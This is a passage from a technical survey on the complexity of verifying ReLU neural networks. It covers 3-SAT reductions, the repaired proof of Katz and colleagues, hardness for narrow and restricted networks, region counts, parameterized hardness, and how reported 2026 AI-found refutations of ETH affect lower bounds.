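g(x) = 1 + x₁ − x₂ − x₃

A solution to the linear program is a point in the box where this is at least 2 and the constraints from the pattern hold, such as x₁ ≥ ½ and x₂ ≤ ½. The only solution is (1, 0, 0).

In the pattern for (1, 1, 0), the ReLUs for x₁ − ½, x₂ − ½ and ½ − x₃ are on, as is the one in the second clause gadget. All the variables cancel, so g(x) = 1 throughout the region and the linear program has no solution. This rules out only one of the 2^8 = 256 on/off patterns of eight ReLUs.

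The linear program also fills the gap in the argument by Katz and colleagues. Sälzer and Lange apply the standard theorem that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. This holds because an optimum can be found at a corner of the region of solutions. A corner is the solution of a system of linear equations, so its coordinates are fractions of limited length. An input that reaches the target can therefore serve as a valid proof, provided it is chosen to be short enough.

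Sälzer and Lange conclude that the guesswork comes from the ReLUs, not the continuous inputs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, an algorithm can try every combination of ReLUs being on or off in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. They also considered encoding the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. A variable that is either 0 or 1 can switch each ReLU on or off. But this encoding needs a limit on the size of every unit's input, which is only certain to exist if the property bounds the network's inputs.

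### Why proving a property is coNP-complete

To turn the reduction into a result about verification, take the following property of the network built from a formula:

for every x in [0,1]^n, g(x) is at most m − ½

If the formula is satisfiable, g reaches m and the property is false. Otherwise, g never exceeds m − 1 and the property is true. A fast verifier could therefore test quickly for unsatisfiability. This problem is 3-SAT with the yes and no answers swapped, so it is coNP-complete, and verification is therefore coNP-hard.

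*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves that verification is also in coNP for networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLUs. A no-answer again needs a short proof. The set Y of acceptable outputs may be defined by several inequalities, but a counterexample only has to violate one of them. The proof therefore gives the counterexample's activation pattern and states which inequality it violates. A computer can then use a linear program to find the largest possible violation under that pattern and check that it is greater than 0. Together with the coNP-hardness result, this makes verification coNP-complete.

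Wurm proved that local robustness is also in coNP if the distance between two inputs is either the largest difference in any coordinate or the sum of the differences. With either distance, the inputs within a given distance of a point form a set with flat sides, which linear inequalities can describe. The argument does not carry over to Euclidean distance, because the set is then a ball, which has a curved surface. Combined with the "accept" and "reject" classifier, Wurm's result shows that local robustness is coNP-complete when the distance is the largest difference in any coordinate.

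A better proof format would probably not help in the worst case. Suppose some format gave every true property of every ReLU network a short proof that a computer could check in polynomial time. Then verification would be in NP, and so would every other problem in coNP, because they all reduce to it. NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are different, some networks have true properties with no short proof in any such format, so even an unlimited search would not find one.

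### The flaws in the original proof

Researchers often credit the NP-completeness result to Katz and colleagues, who stated it in 2017 and gave a proof in an appendix. Their reduction from 3-SAT used the same clause gadget as above and added up the results. This part of the proof is correct for inputs of 0 and 1.

The mistake was in the extension to continuous inputs. Katz and colleagues chose a very small number ε and gave each variable a gadget that computes

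ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

They required its output to be between 0 and ε and stated that this forces x to be within ε of 0 or 1. But the output is between 0 and ε for every x between 0 and 1, so the requirement excludes none of these values. Sälzer and Lange give the counterexample x = 2ε, where both ReLUs output 0 although x is too far from 0.

The midpoint of the box meets the requirement on every variable, and every clause gadget outputs 1 there. The translation as printed therefore produces a reachable target for every 3-SAT formula, including the unsatisfiable one with eight clauses.

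Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty gadget with the binary gadget b(x), which is 0 only at 0 and 1. They first gave each variable its own output and required all of these outputs to be 0. This removes the need to restrict the inputs to a box, because a positive value for one variable can't make up for a failure elsewhere. Merging the gadgets produced the version with one hidden layer and a single output.

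Katz and colleagues also repaired the gadget themselves, in a longer version of their paper that came out while Sälzer and Lange's was being published. They kept the formula but required the output to be at least ε/2, which does force x to be within ε/2 of 0 or 1. According to Sälzer and Lange, the longer version still did not explain why a short input always exists.

Sälzer and Lange found a related error in a 2018 proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, which used the sign of a number to represent true or false. This fails because two numbers with the same sign can have different signs after the network adds the same amount to both. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1.

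Despite the errors, Sälzer and Lange wrote that there was "no reason to doubt the NP-completeness claim", and their repairs confirmed it. The errors also did not affect Reluplex, whose soundness and completeness do not depend on how hard the problem is. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) describes the result as "claimed" in the earlier papers and "shown" in the two by Sälzer and Lange. The reduction also has a practical use, since the annual verification competition has a benchmark of networks built from 3-SAT formulas.

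## How simple can a network be and still be hard to verify?

Reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, because the reduction from 3-SAT needs nothing larger. Without a hidden layer, the network is affine, and linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time.

The networks from the reduction are unusual in other ways, though. Their weights are all −1, 0 or 1, some of their ReLUs take three inputs, and their hidden layer grows with the formula. Researchers have asked whether networks without these features are easier to verify, and in most cases they are not.

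### Weights and biases

Trained networks are unlikely to contain exactly the constants that the reduction uses. But Sälzer and Lange proved that reachability remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, where c and d can be any positive rational numbers.

Their construction changes the numbers that stand for true and false. In place of the binary gadget, it uses

d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx)

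which is 0 at only two points, x = 1/c (true) and x = −d/c² (false). With the constants −2, 0 and 1, for example, the gadget computes 1 − 2ReLU(−2x) − 2ReLU(x), which is 0 only at ½ and −¼.

The construction can no longer use 1 − x for negation, so each variable gets a second input, x̄. Another gadget computes −cx − cx̄, and the property requires this to be 0, which forces x̄ to equal −x. Clause gadgets take x as input for a plain literal and x̄ for a negated one. When a gadget needs a larger or smaller constant, the network passes d through pairs of units with weight −c, and each pair multiplies the value by c². The resulting network has eight layers, counting the input layer.

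Some of these units apply no activation function. Two ReLUs can replace such a unit, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), but the replacement needs the negative of every weight, so it stays within the permitted constants only if c = d.

Reachability is hard even when every weight and bias is −c or c, so that none is zero. The property can include the constraint x̄ = −x. Giving x and x̄ the same weight then cancels them, which has the same effect as a weight of 0. Every unit in such a network is connected to every unit in the previous layer, so the hardness does not depend on sparse connections.

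Having both positive and negative weights matters. If no weight is negative, raising an input can never lower the output. A verifier can then check whether the output can reach a threshold on a box of inputs by running the network once, with every input at its highest allowed value.

Alsmann and colleagues proved that reachability is still NP-complete when the weights and biases are limited to a fixed-width number format.

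### Few inputs per ReLU

The ReLU in a clause gadget reads three variables. Sälzer and Lange reduced this to two by nesting ReLUs:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − l₁ − l₂) − l₃))

When the literals are 0 or 1, the innermost ReLU outputs 1 only if l₁ and l₂ are both false. The middle ReLU outputs 1 only if l₃ is also false, and the outer ReLU swaps 0 and 1.

We must also avoid connecting every gadget directly to the output unit. Extra layers can add the gadgets' outputs in pairs, since a ReLU leaves nonnegative sums unchanged. To keep the sums nonnegative, we can drop the "− ½" from each binary gadget and raise the target from m to m + n/2.

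Verification remains NP-hard even if each ReLU has only one input, as long as the output units can have several. In this version, each clause has its own output, l₁ + l₂ + l₃, which is computed without ReLUs, and the property requires each of these outputs to be at least 1. ReLUs appear only in the binary gadgets, where each takes one variable as input. Another output sums the binary gadgets, and the property requires it to be 0. With inputs between 0 and 1, this again forces every input to be 0 or 1.

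Verification is no longer hard if all these restrictions are combined. If a network has one hidden layer, one output and only one input per ReLU, its output is a sum of one-variable functions, so a verifier can find the maximum over a box by maximizing each function separately. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses the same idea to show that some questions about such sums take polynomial time if the extremes of each function are easy to compute. Reachability is hard only if the variables interact, either inside the network or through a property that constrains several outputs.

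### Robustness around one input

Local robustness is hard to verify even though it allows less choice of input set than reachability does, as the earlier example of the "accept" and "reject" classifier on the box [0,1]^n shows.

Wurm used the same box but handled fractional inputs differently. For a variable with input x, the plain literal is ReLU(2x − 1) and the negated literal is ReLU(1 − 2x). At most one of the two is positive, and both are 0 at x = ½. Each clause gadget adds its three literals and caps the sum at 1, and the network outputs the total over all m clauses.

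If an assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding corner of the box gives the output m. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every input leaves some clause with no positive literal, so the output is at most m − 1. Otherwise, setting the positive literals to true would satisfy the formula. The construction needs no gadgets to force the inputs to be binary, because a fractional input cannot make a literal and its negation both positive.

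The output at the midpoint is 0, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the output stays within m − ½ of that value for every input within ½ of the midpoint. This condition is a form of robustness for networks that output a quantity instead of a label. Wurm proved that deciding whether a network has this form of robustness is also coNP-complete, again with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate.

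The hardness result extends to Euclidean distance, although the proof of membership in coNP does not. Wurm's method adds layers in front of the network that map the ball of nearby inputs onto a set with flat sides, leaving points already in that set unmoved. The original network receives exactly the points in that set, so verifying the new network on the ball is at least as hard as verifying the original network on the set.

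### Packing an assignment into one number

The constructions so far have one input per variable, and their layers widen as the formula grows. Networks with only a few units per layer can also be hard to verify. They carry only a few numbers from one layer to the next, but each number can have many digits. Olivier Bournez, Johanne Cohen, Laura Cohen and Adrian Wurm use this in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* to build such networks with one input and four units per layer.

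They write an assignment as a number u between 0 and 1 in base 4. The ith digit after the point is 1 if the ith variable is true and 3 if it is false. In the two-clause formula "(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)", one satisfying assignment makes x₁ true and the other two variables false. Its digits are 1, 3 and 3, so

u = 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64

The eight assignments of three variables become 21/64, 23/64, 29/64, 31/64, 53/64, 55/64, 61/64 and 63/64.

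Ordinary binary digits would not work. The first binary digit changes from 0 to 1 at ½, so a function that reads it must jump there, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. With the base-4 digits 1 and 3, numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers whose first digit is 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap from ½ to ¾ leaves room for a continuous function to climb from one value to the other:

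lead(u) = 1 + 8ReLU(u − ½) − 8ReLU(u − ¾)

The function lead(u) is 1 for u ≤ ½ and 3 for u ≥ ¾, so it returns the first digit of every valid encoding. The function 4u − lead(u) then removes that digit and moves the others forward one place. For u = 31/64, the first digit is 1, and removing it leaves 31/16 − 1 = 15/16, which has the digits 3 and 3.

### Rejecting numbers that are not encodings

A verifier must consider every u from 0 to 1, and almost none of these numbers is a valid encoding. The network cannot round u to the nearest valid one. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that any continuous function from an interval, or any other convex set, to valid encodings is constant. A continuous function cannot get from one encoding to another without passing through the numbers between them.

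The alternative is to compute an error that is 0 for valid encodings. The ideal version uses the function F:

- F(u) = 4u − 1 if u is at least ¼ and less than ½
- F(u) = 4u − 3 if u is at least ¾
- F(u) = 1 for all other u

If a number's first base-4 digit is 1 or 3, F removes that digit. Otherwise, F maps the number to 1. Since F(1) = 1, a number mapped to 1 stays there. For example, applying F three times takes 31/64 to 15/16, then 3/4, then 0. The decimal number 0.3 has 0 as its second base-4 digit, so it goes to 0.2, then 1, then 1 again. With n variables, applying F n times gives 0 for the 2^n valid encodings and for no other number.

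A ReLU network cannot compute F exactly, because the network's output is continuous and F jumps from 1 to 0 at ¼ and ¾. The network instead replaces each jump with a steep ramp of width ε just below that point. The resulting function can be written as nested maximums and minimums of affine functions of u. Each maximum or minimum takes one ReLU, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). A second unit in each layer carries u forward, so the width is 2.

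Because of the ramps, some invalid numbers also reach 0. For example, ¼ − 15ε/16 lies on the first ramp, which sends it to 15/16, and two more applications give 0. Every such number lies within ε of a shorter encoding, whose digits are some 1s and 3s followed by zeros. Here that encoding is ¼, whose only nonzero digit is 1.

A further stage makes these numbers harmless by rebuilding u from its first n digits. Because lead(0) = 1, this stage fills in missing digits with 1s, so a number near ¼ becomes one near 21/64, which encodes the assignment where all three variables are true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment violates at least one clause, and the network still detects the violation.

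For this to work, ε must be extremely small, because later layers can magnify an error by an exponentially large factor. The construction sets

ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)

for m clauses and n variables. For the two-clause formula this is 4^−26, or about 2.2 × 10^−16, which is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in standard double precision. For 200 clauses and 50 variables, the weight 1/ε takes about 120,600 bits to write down. That is still polynomial in the length of the formula, so the reduction is valid, but no standard number format could store the weight.

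### Reading the clauses in sequence

The network checks one clause at a time while carrying two numbers, u and a record p that starts at 0. For each clause it does the following:

1. Replace p with ¾ + p/4. This writes the digit 3 at the front of p, as a flag for "not yet satisfied", and moves the earlier digits back.
2. Read the first digit of u. If it makes a literal in the clause true and the flag is still 3, subtract ¾ from p to change the flag to 0.
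3. Move the digit that was just read from the front of u to the end.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining variables, after which u has its original value again.

Step 2 also relies on a gap in the values of p. For valid encodings, p is at least ¾ while the flag is 3 and at most ¼ once the flag is 0, so a continuous function can subtract ¾ in the first case and nothing in the second.

The table follows the assignment where x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false, which is encoded as 23/64. This assignment satisfies the first clause of the formula but not the second.

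| Step | Digit read | u afterward | p afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 23/64 | 0 |
| Open clause 1 | – | 23/64 | ¾ |
| Read x₁ | 1 | 29/64 | 0 |
| Read x₂ | 1 | 53/64 | 0 |
| Read x₃ | 3 | 23/64 | 0 |
| Open clause 2 | – | 23/64 | ¾ |
| Read x₁ | 1 | 29/64 | ¾ |
| Read x₂ | 1 | 53/64 | ¾ |
| Read x₃ | 3 | 23/64 | ¾ |

The final p has the base-4 digits 3 and 0, so clause 2 failed and clause 1 did not. For 31/64, the same steps end with p = 0.

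Two units are enough to compute each step, and a third holds the number that the step does not change. The network therefore has width 3 and depth proportional to mn. If the property applies only to valid encodings, this construction already proves that reachability is NP-complete at width 3.

To cover all u from 0 to 1, a fourth unit carries the error from the repeated use of F through the clause stages to a last stage, which adds it to the number of 3s in p. The last stage counts the 3s because p itself can be very small, and is only 3/4^m when just the first clause fails. The output is 0 for some u if the formula is satisfiable, and at least ½ for every u if it is not. So reachability is NP-complete at width 4, and verifying that the output is always at least ½ is coNP-complete. Bournez and colleagues also reached width 4, with a four-input network that simulates a Turing machine whose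 tape is stored in base-4 digits.

### Where the boundary lies

At width 1, each layer turns one number h into ReLU(ah + b). This function is monotonic, and so is a chain of such layers. As the input u goes from 0 to 1, the output never reverses direction and covers every value between its two endpoints, so running the network at 0 and at 1 gives the exact range of outputs. Checking only the valid encodings also takes polynomial time, because the inputs that reach the target form a single interval, which a program can search for an encoding digit by digit.

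Nobody knows the complexity of verification at width 2 or 3 for all inputs from 0 to 1, or at width 2 for valid encodings. At width 3, no unit is free to carry the error past the clause stages. Using the error as the starting value of p would save a unit but give wrong answers for some inputs on the ramps. At width 2, the easy method for width 1 fails because the repeated version of F has width 2 and reaches 0 in at least 2^n separate places. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* conjectures that width 2 is already NP-hard.

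The table gives the complexity of reachability, except in the row for local robustness.

| Restriction | Complexity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No ReLUs | Polynomial time | Linear programming |
| Fixed limit on the number of ReLUs | Polynomial time | Try every activation pattern |
| One hidden layer, one output | NP-complete | Add up all the gadgets |
| Weights and biases −c, 0 and d | NP-complete | New numbers for true and false |
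| Weights and biases −c and c | NP-complete | Paired inputs cancel |
| Two inputs per unit | NP-complete | Nested clause gadgets |
| One input per ReLU, several outputs | NP-complete | The property checks the clauses |
| One input per ReLU, one hidden layer, one output, inputs in a box | Polynomial time | Maximize over each input separately |
| Local robustness, largest coordinate difference | coNP-complete | The box surrounds its midpoint |
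| Width 1, one input from 0 to 1 | Polynomial time | Output moves in one direction |
| Width 2 or 3, one input from 0 to 1 | Open | – |
| Width 4, one input from 0 to 1 | NP-complete | Base-4 digits and an error term |
| Width 2, valid encodings only | Open | – |
| Width 3, valid encodings only | NP-complete | Base-4 digits |

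## How long must a verifier run in the worst case?

The simplest exact verifier solves one linear program for every activation pattern. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N patterns. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90. Many of these patterns may not occur for any input. The number that do occur depends on how many inputs the network has and how its ReLUs are divided into layers.

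### Regions with one hidden layer

A ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off where an affine function of the network's inputs equals 0. With two inputs, these points form a line, and with d inputs they form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in d dimensions. The hyperplanes of all the ReLUs in the layer cut the input space into regions. If the network has only one hidden layer, every input inside a region has the same activation pattern, so the verifier needs one linear program per region.

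For two inputs, we can count the regions by drawing the lines one at a time. The kth line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most k pieces. Each piece cuts one existing region in two, so the line adds at most k regions. With 100 ReLUs there are at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) on/off patterns.

The general limit for d inputs is

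C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d)

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N ReLUs. For a fixed d, this grows like N^d. If d is at least N, the sum is 2^N and the limit saves nothing. A classifier of 784-pixel images with 300 ReLUs in one hidden layer could therefore have all 2^300 regions.

The verifier also has to find the regions without testing all 2^N patterns. It can add the ReLUs one at a time, keeping a list of the regions so far, and use linear programming to check whether each new ReLU's hyperplane passes through each region. With 100 ReLUs and two inputs, this takes at most 100 × 5,051 checks, or about half a million.

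Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, used this kind of enumeration to prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer takes time polynomial in the number of ReLUs. Their theorem assumes that the numbers of inputs and outputs, the set of allowed inputs and the set of acceptable outputs are all fixed. Both sets must be convex and bounded, with flat sides. The running time is still exponential in the number of inputs, so the theorem is consistent with the reduction from 3-SAT, which uses one input per variable.

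### How depth multiplies the regions

The limit fails for deeper networks. A ReLU in the second hidden layer receives a function that is affine only within each region of the first layer, so it can switch on and off many times along a straight line. The standard example, due to Matus Telgarsky, repeats a tent map:

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

T(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. It therefore covers the interval from 0 to 1 twice, so applying T again gives two tents, with four straight pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Fifty layers use 100 ReLUs and produce 2^50 pieces, or about 1.1 × 10^15. A single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs with one input can produce at most 101 pieces.

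A network can have many linear pieces and still be easy to verify. The tent map T maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, so the output of the repeated tent map also ranges from exactly 0 to 1, however many layers there are. Proving that verification is hard requires a reduction, such as the one by Bournez and colleagues for networks with one input and four units per layer.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an enumeration method for networks of any depth. It goes through the layers in order and stores, for each region, the affine function that the network computes there. Within a region, the ReLUs of the next layer switch at hyperplanes, so a layer of width n cuts the region into at most about n^d parts, where d is the number of inputs. L hidden layers therefore give at most about n^(Ld) regions.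 The method then solves one linear program for each output inequality in each region. This takes polynomial time if the depth and the number of inputs are both fixed.

The table applies these limits to networks the size of those in ACAS Xu, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs.

| Arrangement of the 300 ReLUs | Most regions possible, by these limits |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 300 | 2.0 × 10^10 |
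| Six hidden layers of 50, as in ACAS Xu | 1.8 × 10^38 |
| Counting all on/off patterns | 2.0 × 10^90 |

A verifier that solves a million linear programs per second would take less than six hours on the one-layer network, but could take 6 × 10^24 years on the six-layer network. Real verifiers use branch and bound, which can settle many patterns at once, so they don't need to visit every region.

Rewriting a deep network in a form that is easier to enumerate may not help either. Ferlez and Shoukry also proved a polynomial-time result for two-level lattice networks. These networks compute a list of affine functions, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest of the minimums. The verifier cuts the input space wherever two of the affine functions are equal. Within each resulting region, the order of the functions' values never changes, so the same function always gives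 the output.

Lattice networks can represent every function that a ReLU network computes, but they need to include every distinct affine function that appears in the output. The 50-layer tent map has 2^50 of these functions. The verifier would run in time polynomial in the size of the lattice network, but that network would be exponentially larger than the original ReLU network.

### Must the exponent grow with the number of inputs?

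When the depth and the number of inputs d are both fixed, enumeration takes polynomial time, but the exponent rises with d. A better algorithm might take time f(d)·s^c, where s is the length of the problem, c is a constant, and f is any computable function. The number of inputs would then affect only the factor f(d), not the exponent of s. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable (FPT).

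Two graph problems show the difference. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses them to introduce the subject:

- Vertex cover asks whether some k vertices of a graph touch every edge. An algorithm can pick any edge that is still untouched and try each of its two ends in turn. After k choices the set is full, so there are at most 2^k combinations to try, and the problem is FPT.
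- Clique asks whether some k vertices are all joined to each other. Trying every set of k vertices takes about n^k steps for n vertices, and nobody knows an FPT algorithm.

For 1,000 vertices and k = 10, 2^k·n² is about a billion, while n^k is 10^30.

The class W[1] contains the problems that reduce to clique with a clique size that depends only on the original parameter, not on the length of the input. A problem is W[1]-hard if clique reduces to it in the same way. An FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for clique, and so for everything in W[1]. Theorists generally assume that no such algorithm exists. Molter compares this assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], to P ≠ NP.

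Froese and colleagues proved that reachability is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer, which resolved a problem posed as open at a 2025 conference. The usual reduction from 3-SAT cannot be used to prove this, because it needs more inputs as the formula grows. Froese and colleagues instead reduced from a version of clique where every vertex has one of k colors and the clique must contain one vertex of each color. The reduction produces a network with only k inputs, however large the graph is.

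A simplified version of the construction uses a narrow spike made from three ReLUs:

S(t) = 4ReLU(t + ¼) − 8ReLU(t) + 4ReLU(t − ¼)

S(t) is 1 at t = 0 and falls to 0 at a distance of ¼. Each vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. Suppose that the red vertices are 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. The network has one input for each color, and its output is the sum of two kinds of spikes:

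- For each vertex, a spike where the input for its color equals the vertex's number.
- For each edge, a spike where the inputs for its two colors add up to the sum of its ends.

If the vertices 1, 8 and 13 are all joined to each other, the input (1, 8, 13) hits a spike for each of the three colors and for each of the three pairs of colors, so the output is 6.

Without such a clique, the output can't exceed 5. Each of the three colors and three pairs of colors contributes at most 1, so a total above 5 needs a positive contribution from all six. Every input is then within ¼ of a vertex's number, and every sum of two inputs is within ¼ of an edge's sum. The two vertices' numbers therefore add up to within ¾ of the edge's sum. Both sums are whole numbers, so they must be equal, and the edge joins exactly those two vertices. The same holds for all three pairs, so the three vertices would form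 a clique.

This works only if the sums are different. If the red vertices were numbered 1 and 2 and the green ones 3 and 4, an edge between 1 and 4 would have the same sum, 5, as an edge between 2 and 3.

Additional layers make the problem harder. Froese and colleagues proved that reachability with L hidden layers is W[L]-hard in the number of inputs, where W[1] is the lowest level of the hierarchy W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on. Even with a single input, reachability is hard for every level of this hierarchy when the parameter is the depth.

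Some other questions about networks are easier in this respect. For example, an algorithm can check whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output, and its running time is (d + 1)^d times a fixed power of the network's size. Froese and colleagues showed that this question also becomes hard for networks with more than one hidden layer.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

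W[1]-hardness does not rule out algorithms much faster than enumeration. An algorithm with a running time of about n^√d would not be FPT, but with 100 inputs it would replace n^100 with n^10. To rule out such an algorithm, Froese and colleagues used a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) time, up to polynomial factors. ETH implies that no algorithm solves clique in f(k)·n^o(k) time, where o(k) is anything that grows more slowly than k. The reduction from clique gives the same bound for verification with d in place of k, so if ETH holds, enumeration is close to optimal for networks of fixed depth.

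ETH is false, because the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refute it. In OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26, the company announced the first of them. For n variables and m clauses, its running time is a polynomial in n + m multiplied by

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Since √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. The slightly faster 2^O(n/√log n) given earlier applies when the number of clauses is proportional to n.

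OpenAI's model found the proof on October 16, and the company checked it the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step (Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*). The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic published its own proof, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler ones. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to lead a review of OpenAI's work with Ryan Williams, but said their participation was not a certification.

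Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)". It has five satisfying assignments, which the method counts as follows:

1. Replace x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is an adjustable number. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged.
2. Set T = 1. The second clause now mentions only x₃, so the clauses no longer share a variable. The first has three satisfying assignments and the second has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
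3. Work out how the count changes with T. In this example it is the straight line 5 − 2T, so its slope is −2.
4. Follow the line from 3 at T = 1 back to T = 0, where it gives the true count, 5.

For larger formulas, the count is a higher-degree polynomial in T. The algorithm reconstructs this polynomial from several values of T at which the formula nearly separates into small groups of variables.

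### Which lower bounds survive?

Reachability is NP-complete and W[1]-hard whether or not ETH holds, because reductions prove both results. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one argument for that assumption, but the assumption may still be true.

Only the precise bounds lose their support, including the claim that enumeration is close to optimal. They may still be true. Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false, and there is no known way to use the new 3-SAT algorithms to solve clique in n^o(k) time.

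*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes one replacement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. SH states that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length s in 2^(s^(1−ε)) time, for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, because they divide the exponent by less than any fixed power of n.

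The lower bound depends on how large a network the reduction produces from a formula. The 3-SAT reduction with one hidden layer produces m + 2n ReLUs, proportional to the formula's size, so under the Satisfiability Hypothesis a verifier cannot run in 2^(N^0.99) time for N ReLUs. The reduction to networks of width 4 needs a number of units proportional to mn, which can grow as the square of the formula's size, so it rules out only a running time of 2^(N^0.49).

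The Satisfiability Hypothesis is not known to restore the bound for the number of inputs, but Molter describes another proposal, by Szeider, that does. It concerns finding a clique with one vertex from each row in a graph whose vertices form a grid with k rows and k columns. There are k^k ways to choose the vertices, or 2^(k log k) with logarithms to base 2. Szeider's k×k Clique Hypothesis states that no algorithm solves this problem in 2^o(k log k) time. If so, f(k)·n^o(k) time is again ruled out for clique, and the reduction by Froese and colleagues extends the bound to verification.

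| Statement about exact verification | Assumption needed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability is NP-complete | None | Proved |
| Reachability is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d | None | Proved |
| No polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | Assumption open |
| No algorithm with time f(d)·s^c | FPT ≠ W[1] | Assumption open |
| No algorithm with time 2^(N^0.99) for N ReLUs | Satisfiability Hypothesis | Assumption open |
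| No algorithm with time 2^o(N) for N ReLUs | ETH | Assumption false |
| No algorithm with time f(d)·n^o(d) at fixed depth | ETH, or the k×k Clique Hypothesis | ETH false, the other open |

The replacements are only conjectures, and similar conjectures failed in October 2026. Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic also found algorithms that beat the conjectured limits for two other standard problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to 0, and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails too.

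### Does a faster 3-SAT algorithm speed up verification?

Using the new algorithm for verification would require translating verification into 3-SAT, the reverse of the hardness proof's translation. This is possible because reachability is in NP, but the resulting formula is too large to be useful for typical networks. One variable per ReLU is enough to record an activation pattern, but checking the pattern also requires variables for the intermediate results of the arithmetic.

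An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights. If it computes with 32-bit numbers, multiplying by one weight takes on the order of 1,000 logic gates, so the formula has roughly 13 million variables. Even if the constant in the O were 1, an algorithm that takes 2^(n/√log n) time would need about 2^(3 million) steps. Trying every activation pattern would be far faster, since it requires solving only 2^300 linear programs.

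Much smaller increases also cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses graph problems whose solutions must be connected sets of vertices. The natural formula for a graph with n vertices has about n log n variables. Dividing n log n by √log n leaves n√log n, which is more than n, so the new algorithm is slower than trying all 2^n sets. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, for which the algorithm gives no improvement.

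The speed-up does carry over to networks with short translations. For example, if a network with 0/1 inputs comes from a circuit whose gates each read at most two bits, a few clauses can describe each ReLU. The number of variables is then proportional to the number of ReLUs.

Even then, the improvement is purely theoretical. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees a running time below 2^n only for formulas too large for any computer to store, in which the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

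### P versus NP

Every open assumption in the table implies that P and NP differ, because a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would also solve clique in polynomial time. If P equals NP, exact verification has a polynomial-time algorithm. The running time of the new 3-SAT algorithms is far from polynomial, so they leave open whether P equals NP, as Eurasia Review points out.

Another result from November 2026 is closer in subject but doesn't settle it either. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs, about six hours apart and both with Lean versions, that VP and VNP are different. Leslie Valiant posed this problem in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. Roughly, VP consists of the polynomials that small circuits can compute using only addition and multiplication. VNP also includes certain sums of exponentially many terms, and the result means that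 small circuits cannot compute all of these.

Unlike such a circuit, a program that decides satisfiability can inspect individual bits and choose its next step based on them, and it only has to be right when the inputs are 0s and 1s. The separation of VP from VNP therefore does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability or for verification. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks the result may bring researchers closer to resolving P versus NP, but that they will probably need new approaches.

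## Is verification easier if an approximate answer will do?

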